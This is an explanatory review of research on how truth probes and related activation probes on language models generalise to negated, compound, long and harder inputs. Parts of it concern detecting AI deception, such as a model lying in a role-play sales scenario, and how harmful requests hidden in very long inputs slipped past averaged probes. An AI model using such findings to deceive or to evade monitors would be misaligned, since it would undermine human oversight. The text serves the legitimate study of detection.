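Probes for truth, like probes for grammar, can rely on shortcut features, and testing them on more complex statements can reveal this. Researchers usually train such a probe on short statements like "The city of Beijing is in China", about half of them false, and test it on statements that contain "not", "and" or "or". They don't need a hardness score, because they write the harder statements themselves.

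The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so only a vector at the end of a statement can contain information about all of it. The probe classifies the statement as true or false from that one vector.

### New topics and new structures

Many of these studies also change the topic between training and testing, which tests something else. If "The city of Beijing is in China" is a typical training statement, the test can differ from it in these ways:

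| What changes | Test statement |
|---|---|
| topic | The Spanish word "uno" means "one". |
| structure | The city of Beijing is not in China. |
| topic and structure | The Spanish word "uno" does not mean "one". |

If a probe is trained on statements about cities, testing it on another topic can expose a cue tied to cities, such as a tendency for statements ending in "China" to be true. But a probe can pass this test with a cue that works for simple statements on any topic. Changing the structure of the statements can expose such a cue, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth while leaving nearly all of its words in place. If a test changes both topic and structure, the researcher also needs scores for a change of topic alone to tell how much of the drop in score comes from the new structure.

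### Probes that fail on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether a truth probe trained almost entirely on affirmative statements (those without negation) also works on negated ones. The probe was a small network with three hidden layers, designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which they rebuilt for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They trained it on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, leaving one topic out. They then tested it on that topic, first with affirmative statements and then with negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

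| Accuracy (%) on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scientific facts, affirmative | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| scientific facts, negated | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| scientific facts, negated, after extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| companies, affirmative | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| companies, negated | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| companies, negated, after extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

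The probes worked on a new topic, but most scored below chance on negated statements about the same topic. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as its affirmative version, so it would be right only where it had been wrong on the affirmative one. At layer 56, such a probe would score about 18% on the negated scientific facts. The actual probe scored 37%, so "not" affected its answers, but too weakly to bring its accuracy up to chance.

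Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic to the training data. They found the results surprisingly poor and concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth. However, the probe for scientific facts trained on 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so such a feature would have given the wrong answer on only about 3% of its training data. The added data may even have done some harm, because a probe that had learned to answer "true" to statements about the earth orbiting the sun would be wrong about the negated version.

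They had no more success with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no truth labels. CCS trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and rewards it for giving one a probability near 1 and the other near 0. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

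### How a direction can flip under negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest a shortcut that would explain such failures. A model might represent how closely two things are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. For statements about cities, this feature and truth line up as follows:

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China. | yes | yes |
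| Beijing is in Japan. | no | no |
| Beijing is not in China. | no | yes |
| Beijing is not in Japan. | yes | no |

The two columns are identical for the affirmative statements, so a probe can fit the training data equally well using either feature. For the negated statements, the columns are exact opposites.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this pattern with two directions in the space of vectors. They approximate the vector of a statement as

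$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector of statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The number $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, $t_G$, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, does the same when a statement is affirmative but points the opposite way when it is negated. In the table above, $\tau p$ is +1 exactly where the two names are closely associated, so $t_P$ behaves just as Marks and Tegmark's association feature would.

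The simplest linear probe can illustrate why a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails. It subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the result as its direction. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing.

1. For affirmative statements $p = 1$, so true and false statements differ along $t_G + t_P$, and the probe learns that direction.
2. For a negated statement, the part of the vector that depends on truth is $\tau(t_G - t_P)$.
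3. The probe's score for this part is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot \tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the score has the right sign for negated statements, so the probe works on them too. If the two are equally long, truth has no effect on the score and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

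Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases within one model, LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and negated statements separated along the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they aligned. Marks and Tegmark interpret this as a shift from features like association to a more abstract feature, perhaps truth. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may therefore fail on negated ones at one layer and succeed at another, although Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still failed in the late layers of LLaMA 30b.

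The same model shows how many negated training statements a mass-mean probe needs. If a share $s$ of the training statements is negated, and each kind is half true, the probe's direction is proportional to

$$t_G + (1 - 2s)\, t_P.$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ drops out and only the general direction remains. With 3% negated statements, $t_P$ keeps 94% of its weight. This calculation suggests why the extra training helped Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little, although those probes were nonlinear and could in principle have made better use of a few examples.

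In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose how a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. They found supporting evidence in pretrained models, but their full account comes from the toy model.

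### Training with negations and other opposites

Marks and Tegmark tested linear probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple, unambiguous statements because they wanted to study how a model represents truth, not how much knowledge it contains. They trained some probes only on affirmative statements about cities, and others on the same statements and their negations.

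Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the probes' average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish words. This was an easier test than extrapolating to negation, since the probes only had to apply what they had learned about negation to a new topic. The improvement still shows that the vectors contain a usable truth feature that probes trained only on affirmative statements did not isolate.

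Another comparison avoids this problem. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", then added statements with "smaller than". Adding these also improved accuracy on the other datasets, although they look very different from number comparisons and the training data still contained no "not". For the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish words, whichever training method Marks and Tegmark used. Probes generalised better on larger models.

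Negated statements are useful for excluding another shortcut, the probability of the text itself. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was:

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell probable from improbable text. These probes did well on affirmative statements about Spanish words but worse than guessing on datasets where truth and probability conflict. A truth probe that succeeds on both kinds of statement must therefore use something besides probability. It could still be detecting whether people commonly believe a statement, since most people believe both that Beijing is in China and that it isn't in Japan.

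Training on negations may also make probes slightly worse on affirmative statements about other topics. Marks wrote that this usually happened with the 13-billion-parameter model, in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online report on Llama-2-13b-chat. A possible reason, based on Bürger and colleagues' equation, is that both $t_G$ and $t_P$ point towards truth in affirmative statements, so a probe that discards $t_P$ loses a useful cue.

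### Statements with "and" and "or"

Once the training data includes negations, conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or") can serve as the harder test. Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, along with negated versions of every statement, and took vectors from layer 12 of Meta's LLaMA3-8B. The general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98.

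They then trained a single direction on a growing range of statement types. A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities worked for affirmative scientific facts but not for negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this and also improved the separation of true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, even though the training data still contained neither. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions then helped only marginally. The direction therefore generalized to statements more complex than those it was trained on, and the last comparison is a control that shows how little a probe gains from training on the harder types themselves.

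But a probe can score well on conjunctions without detecting whether the whole sentence is true. In both studies, each half of a conjunction is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, so that 50% of conjunctions are true. A probe that detects only whether the second half is true will be right when both halves are true (50% of the time) and when the second half is false (29%). It therefore scores 79%, which is a better baseline for conjunctions than 50%.

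A probe that adds up the truth of the two halves would do better still. Its score would be highest for two true halves, lower for one and lowest for none, so it would rank every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one. The AUROC would be 1 in both cases, even if the vectors did not encode whether the sentence used "and" or "or". Only the threshold would have to differ. For "and" it would fall between the scores for one and two true halves, and for "or" between the scores for none and one. AUROC ignores the threshold, so a stricter test would use one threshold for both types and concentrate on sentences with exactly one true half.

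Bürger and colleagues also tested a classifier with a fixed threshold. Their method, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), learns $t_G$ and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to statements' positions along these two directions. Trained only on simple affirmative and negated statements, it was more accurate on conjunctions and disjunctions than CCS or ordinary logistic regression on the full vector. On German translations of the simple statements, its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than on the English originals.

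Bürger and colleagues found no sign that compound statements need a third major direction for truth. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave two main directions, and adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German statements did not change this. But these types of statement may still have some structure of their own. After the researchers removed both directions from the training vectors, a probe trained on simple statements about cities failed on other topics. Adding conjunctions to its training data let it generalise again, to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics.

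*How well do truth probes generalise?* found more mixed results when it compared eight ways of training linear probes on 18 datasets, most of which differ in topic and question format. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. This measure can make a probe look better than it is. If the best probe scores only 60% on a yes-or-no task, guessing reaches 83% of that. Probes trained on conjunctions about cities generalised far better than those trained on the other simple statements, and neither the report nor Marks had a full explanation. Marks added that disjunctions about cities had never transferred well to or from other datasets. Bürger and colleagues had better results with disjunctions, but they used a newer model and trained on several topics.

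### Different winners on new topics and in role-play

The classifier that does best on new topics may not do best on other kinds of change. Bürger and colleagues also tested classifiers on answers that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about pests. They counted only the 55 clearly truthful answers and the 49 clear lies.

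| Accuracy (%) | New topics | Role-play answers |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| mass-mean probe | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression scored slightly higher than TTPD on new topics but almost 15 points lower in role-play. The role-play texts differ from the training statements in topic, length and structure, and their truth depends on a story, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the loss. *How well do truth probes generalise?* and the first column of this table mainly concern changes of topic, and no one could have predicted the loss from either.

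The errors also had different causes. TTPD scored practically every truthful answer above every lie (an AUROC of about 1.00), so its mistakes came from a misplaced threshold. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of only about 0.86, so its direction itself was worse. TTPD's threshold was also wrong on new topics, where it mislabelled about 200 false statements on cities although its truth direction separated true and false statements perfectly. A drop in accuracy may thus mean only that the scores have shifted, which a few labelled examples could correct.

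Later work has also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight linear probes, including a "Marks/Bürger" truth probe trained this way, on answers from an anti-factual persona. Like the termite scenario, this test changes the context in which a model responds, and it does not show whether the probe handles more complex statements.

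Two later studies, by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, confirmed Levinstein and Herrmann's main result that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann also got disappointing results when they added negated statements to the training data, but the later studies got good results by training on a balance of affirmative and negated statements. However, the later studies also used newer models, cleaner data and linear probes.

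### From short inputs to very long ones

The clearest recent evidence on length comes from probes for harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To make the long ones, Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into large amounts of computer code. They built the harmless long inputs in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

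| Probe | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long harmless inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| attention probe with long inputs in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

An attention probe averages over tokens, giving some more weight than others. The two standard attention probes in the table correspond closely to the extrapolation and control setups, since they share a design and a test set but only one was trained on data that included long inputs. The gap between them is almost 87 points. The long attacks were not hard in themselves, since the control probe missed fewer of them than of the short ones.

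Averaging explains why the linear probe fails. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. In an input of 300 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{200 \cdot 5 - 100}{300} = 3,$$

which is clearly positive. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. The request gets the same token scores in both cases, but the rest of the input swamps them.

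The probe with sliding windows averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although it had trained only on short inputs. The vectors must therefore have contained the necessary information, and the standard attention probe failed because of how it combined them. However, when a probe takes the maximum, a longer input gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens raised false alarms on 1.1% of short harmless inputs and 82% of long ones.

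These results don't transfer directly to truth probes that read a single vector at the end of a statement, because such probes don't average over tokens. Also, the request in the long inputs stayed short and the probe only had to detect it, so these inputs weren't more complex in the way a negated statement is.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing probes for truth in longer texts. They trained probes to predict whether a model's short answers to benchmark questions were correct, then applied them to individual claims in texts of up to 512 tokens about people, books, cities and other subjects. The models included Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Some probes remained useful and were competitive with probes trained on a limited number of labelled claims from the long texts, but results varied between settings.

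In their tests between benchmarks, probes on raw hidden states, the kind of vector that the truth probes above use, were among the best on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on other datasets. Probes on more compressed inputs, such as the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens, declined less. Larger, nonlinear probes generally did worse than linear ones on the new datasets. The move to long texts changed the task, the subject matter and the form of the answers as well as the length, so the losses can't be attributed to length alone. A cleaner test would embed the same claims in short and long texts and include a control probe trained on both.

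## From easy questions to hard ones

Negating a statement about Beijing makes it harder for a probe, but people can check it almost as easily as before. Many other questions are hard for people too, which makes their labels unreliable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that even people who have a doctorate, or are studying for one, can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. A probe trained on such labels would learn some of the mistakes. The practical alternative is to train it on easy questions, which people can label reliably, and hope that it also works on hard ones.

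In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss the same hope for AI systems that do research. Developers could train them on tasks that people can supervise and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people judge badly. But they write that nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over without being able to evaluate the hard task. Experiments avoid this problem by using hard questions with known answers, which researchers use only for scoring.

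### Alice, Bob and twelve sets of questions

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied whether a probe can find the right answer when the model itself gives a wrong one. To do this, they trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob".

Bob's mistakes follow a rule. On addition problems, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "21 + 34 = 65" true and "21 + 34 = 55" false. To decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

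Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions of this kind and fine-tuned eight models on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The original models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, together with Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each set had its own hardness score:

| Questions | A question counts as harder if |
|---|---|
| three sets about cities | the city has fewer inhabitants |
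| one set about the authors of books | the book has fewer ratings on the website Goodreads |
| five sets of arithmetic | the smaller of the two numbers is larger (for squaring, the number itself) |
| science, sentiment and implication | Pythia models have a higher average loss on it |

The easy examples were the easiest quarter of each set, and the hard examples were the hardest quarter. The examples in between were in neither group. Kunz and Kuhlmann's splits also left out a middle group.

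All seven probing methods were linear. Three used the vector at the end of the prompt: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, and difference-in-means (the mass-mean probe that Marks and Tegmark used). The other four used a pair of vectors, one for each possible answer added to the prompt. These were logistic regression and difference-in-means again, plus CCS and the related method CRC, which both find a direction without labels and need labels only to decide which end means "true".

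For each probe, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC on familiar data exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. They preferred early layers because probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output, and so gave Bob's wrong answers.

### Harder questions, with and without Bob

The models allow three kinds of transfer:

| Training questions | Test questions | What changes |
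|---|---|---|
| all of Alice's | all of Bob's | the name |
| Alice's easy ones | Alice's hard ones | the difficulty |
| Alice's easy ones | Bob's hard ones | the difficulty and the name |

Only the transfer from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones tests the effect of difficulty alone. Mallen and colleagues plot the results of this transfer but don't give the numbers in the text, and they describe the loss from training only on easy questions as slight. Difference-in-means probes transferred better than logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis in this test, but not when only the name changed.

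They suggest that features that influence a model's output may also be more stable when the data change. When they altered a model's vectors along the direction that a difference-in-means probe had found, the model's answers changed much more than with the directions from the other two methods. Another possible reason is that logistic regression adjusts its weights to separate the training examples as well as it can, so it can exploit quirks of the easy ones, whereas difference-in-means only compares two averages. Difference-in-means did relatively poorly on familiar data, which fits this account.

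However, a probe can pass this test without detecting truth. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, on both easy and hard questions. A probe that reads only the upcoming answer will therefore transfer from easy questions to hard ones as well as the model's accuracy allows. This shortcut fails in Bob's contexts, because his answers differ from the correct ones.

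### Performance gap recovered

To score the transfer to Bob's hard questions, Mallen and colleagues compare a probe with two others. The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and so shows how well someone would do by trusting Bob. The ceiling is a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

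On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs, reached 0.79 after training only on Alice's easy questions:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} = \frac{0.26}{0.34} \approx 0.76.$$

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, and the small difference comes from rounding. They also trained a logistic regression probe on the correct answers in Bob's own contexts. It reached about 0.86, so Bob's hard questions are not much harder for a probe to read than Alice's. The best transferred probe scored about 0.07 lower, although the two probes read different layers.

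The results for all seven methods help to separate the two changes:

| Probe | PGR, Alice to Bob, all questions | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| difference-in-means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| linear discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| logistic regression on pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| difference-in-means on pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
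| CRC | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Difference-in-means lost 0.07 when difficulty changed as well, while every other method lost 0.12 to 0.14. This is consistent with its better transfer within Alice's questions, but it had almost no such advantage on pairs of vectors.

CCS and CRC, which work without labels, did worse with more data. When they were trained on all the questions, PGR on Bob's hard ones fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and from 0.54 to 0.36 for CRC. Varied wording also hurt both methods. For Mistral 7B, using at least ten phrasings per set reduced CCS's PGR from 0.67 to −0.01, while ordinary logistic regression's rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.70.

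### Datasets where the measure breaks down

The formula divides by the difference between floor and ceiling, so it becomes unstable when the two are close. This happened with the questions about capitals and authors, because the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes. For capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. Logistic regression had a PGR of −0.93 there, even though its AUROC was about 0.85. For authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64 after rounding, and the PGRs of the seven methods ranged from −19.47 to 5.38. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs over datasets before they calculate the overall ratio. PGRs were also low for science questions, where no method exceeded 0.47.

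The population questions failed for a different reason. They ask whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and the hardness score is also based on population. The easiest quarter consists of the largest cities, so the right answer is always yes and a probe has nothing to learn. Mallen and colleagues left this set out of the results.

A high PGR can also be misleading. Most of the hardness scores modestly predicted how well the models did, but city size did not. The best method still had one of its highest PGRs, 0.92, on a set of questions that asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere and used city size as the hardness score. If small cities are no harder for the model than large ones, that result is weak evidence of transfer to harder questions.

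### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues studied difficulty without changing the persona. They used third- to eighth-grade science questions from ARC, high-school and college science and mathematics questions from MMLU, yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems from GSM8k.

They rated hardness in seven ways, though not every rating was available for every collection:

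- the school grade or level of education
- an expert's rating
- the cognitive skill required, from remembering to evaluating
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- a model-based score derived from description length, for which smaller models rated the questions

These difficulty ratings correlated fairly weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure may be easy by another. Under nearly every measure, the models were less accurate on harder questions.

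The main measure compares three scores on the same hard test questions. One comes from training on easy questions, one from training on hard questions, and one from the model without any training examples. The supervision gap recovered is

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

If accuracy is 50% without examples, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, easy training recovers 8 of the 10 points gained from hard training, or 80%. This comparison resembles the one between Kunz and Kuhlmann's extrapolation and control setups, except that their control setup trains on examples of every difficulty.

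The headline result is an SGR of 70% to 100%. It comes from prompting Llama-2-70b with eight or ten solved examples, with no change to the model's weights and no probe. On hard test questions, the estimates were:

| Questions | Hardness measure | SGR (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | school grade | 96 ± 10 |
| ARC | expert rating | 98 ± 36 |
| ARC | cognitive skill | 100 ± 20 |
| MMLU | high school or college | 97 ± 59 |
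| StrategyQA | reasoning steps | 72 ± 93 |
| GSM8k | reasoning steps | 79 ± 60 |

The estimates for ARC are fairly firm, at least when difficulty is measured by school grade or cognitive skill. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so that result alone is compatible with easy examples not helping.

A wider difference in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college-level test questions, prompts with eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap. Prompts with third-grade science questions recovered less, 57%, but were still useful.

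Hase and colleagues think that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, in a way that depends little on difficulty. To test whether the examples merely show the model what format to answer in, they used ChatGPT to generate trivial questions in the same format, such as which of four things is usually yellow. Performance depended on the difficulty of the examples even though the format stayed the same, so format could not be the whole explanation. They could not rule out that some of the hard test questions were in the models' original training data.

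### Linear probes in the same study

Hase and colleagues also trained linear probes. They fed Llama-2-70b each question with one answer option at a time and kept the last token's vectors from the middle and final layers. The probe used these vectors to score each option, and the highest-scoring option was its answer. They trained it on only 160 questions so that enough hard ones were left for testing.

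The paper names linear probes among the methods that show easy-to-hard transfer, but it reports their SGR only in a chart. In summarising SGR, it calls recovery high for prompting and for QLoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but doesn't say the same of probes. The 70% to 100% range therefore shouldn't be quoted as a result for probes.

Their other figures for probes come from training and testing on questions of every difficulty, as in the standard setup. Without written-out reasoning, accuracy was:

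| Method | ARC (%) | MMLU (%) | StrategyQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training examples | 85.9 | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| linear probe | 89.5 | 53.0 | 68.8 |
| prompting with examples | 91.8 | 56.8 | 70.0 |
| QLoRA | 89.5 | 52.8 | 66.4 |

Probes did about as well as QLoRA, or slightly better. They beat the untrained model by only 3.5 points on ARC, 4.7 on MMLU and 6.4 on StrategyQA. If the gaps on hard questions are similar, a one-point change in a probe's accuracy would change its SGR by about 28, 21 or 16 percentage points, respectively, so estimating SGR reliably for probes would require a very large test set.

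Hase and colleagues tested this more directly in two further experiments. In the first, they trained probes on 10 to 320 questions and assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. For the same money, probes trained on easy questions did better on the hard test more often than not than probes trained on hard questions. In the second, they mislabeled hard questions in the MMLU training data at twice the rate of easy ones. Easy training data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. More or cleaner labels can therefore make up for what a probe loses by training on easy questions.

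### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured difficulty entirely by how language models perform. From a public leaderboard, they collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to the questions in each of six collections, including ARC and GSM8k. They then fitted a formula from educational testing, where it describes students and exam questions:

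$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If the difficulty is 2 units higher than the ability, the chance drops to about 12%. This method, called item response theory, estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

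Kordi and colleagues sorted each collection by difficulty into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Then they compared each result with the same model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning mostly improved results on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its results worsened quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the training and test groups differed greatly in difficulty, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

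The disagreement with Hase and colleagues is partly about what to measure:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | mostly human ratings and properties of the text | success rates of thousands of language models |
| Groups | easy and hard, usually with a middle group left out | ten |
| Training | prompting, linear probes and QLoRA | fine-tuning of all weights |
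| Lower comparison | the model without examples | the model before fine-tuning |
| Upper comparison | training on hard questions | none in the same group, only results from neighbouring groups |

The same accuracies can support opposite conclusions, depending on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, 61% after easy training and 61% after hard training. The SGR is 100%, but the improvement over the untrained model is only one point. Something similar may explain the ARC results, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no improvement from training on any group, even on questions of similar difficulty. If so, training produced hardly any benefit that could transfer, and the result isn't evidence that transfer fails. On MMLU-Pro, training helped on groups of similar difficulty but not on distant ones, which does suggest limited transfer.

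Another reason, from Kordi and colleagues, is that human difficulty ratings barely predict which questions are hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model-based difficulty at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and at 0.49 on GSM8k, which was among the highest correlations they found. One of the hardest ARC questions for models came from third grade and asked what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. If an "easy" set contains many questions like this, a model trained on it has already trained on questions that are hard for models, and it will seem to generalise better than it does.

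### What fine-tuning can tell us about probes

Kordi and colleagues did not test probes, and there are good reasons not to apply their result to probes directly. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can damage abilities it had before. This happened on MATH, where training on the supplied solutions made every model much worse, and they had to replace the solutions with text that the models had written. Training a probe leaves the weights unchanged, so even if the probe fails on hard questions, the vectors are just as informative as before.

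The tasks also differ, because a fine-tuned model has to produce the answer, perhaps after several steps of reasoning, whereas a probe only has to recognise a correct answer from a vector the model has already computed. But this difference also makes the good results from prompting weaker evidence for probes. A prompted model can use all of its layers on a hard question, so its success doesn't show that one linear direction works for both easy and hard questions.

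Probes for truth show a more relevant failure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) ranks factual tasks from F0 to F5. Probes trained on one of the three simpler tasks worked well on the other two, but they transferred poorly to the three harder tasks under every prompt tested. The harder tasks include claims about lists of cities, which may require the model to count.

Training probes directly on the harder tasks tests whether the vectors contain the information needed to separate true claims from false ones. On F3, such a probe had an AUROC of about 1.0, so the information was there, and the probes trained on easier tasks did poorly because they failed to extrapolate. On F4, even a probe trained on the task reached only about 0.8, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

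### Probes for difficulty itself

A researcher choosing between human and model-based hardness can also check which of them the model represents. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on about 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty score from the vectors at the end of the prompt. They measured success by the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

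| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC, a mathematics competition | human results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces, a programming competition | human results | 0.81 |
| GSM8k | language models' results | 0.58 |

These figures alone aren't conclusive, because each kind of score covers a different set of problems. GSM8k consists of school arithmetic problems, which may vary less in difficulty than competition problems do.

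*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) largely removes this objection by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same vectors, taken before the model begins its answer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Both were more accurate than predictions from the problem's length or vocabulary. Success rates depend partly on chance, which may lower the second range somewhat. The probe's predictions of success for OpenAI's GPT-OSS also got worse as the model put more effort into reasoning.

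Model-based difficulty can also go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell followed a small Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's representation of human difficulty stayed stable or became clearer, while probes for the GSM8k scores lost up to half their performance in some layers.

The best layer for probing a problem's difficulty depends on the test, as it does for truth. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the AMC problems into 21 languages. Probes on late layers were more accurate when tested in the language they were trained on, but probes on early layers transferred better to other languages.

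### Choosing a hardness score for questions

If a model represents difficulty linearly, a split by difficulty moves the test vectors in a predictable direction. Let $u$ be the direction for difficulty, and suppose a hard question's vector equals a comparable easy one plus $\delta u$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives it the score

$$w \cdot (x + \delta u) = w \cdot x + \delta\,(w \cdot u).$$

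Training a probe only on easy questions does little to push $w \cdot u$ toward zero, because difficulty hardly varies in the training data. Suppose easy true statements score +2, easy false ones score −2, and difficulty subtracts 3. Hard true statements then score −1 and hard false ones −5. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies every hard statement as false and is right half the time, but its AUROC is still 1.

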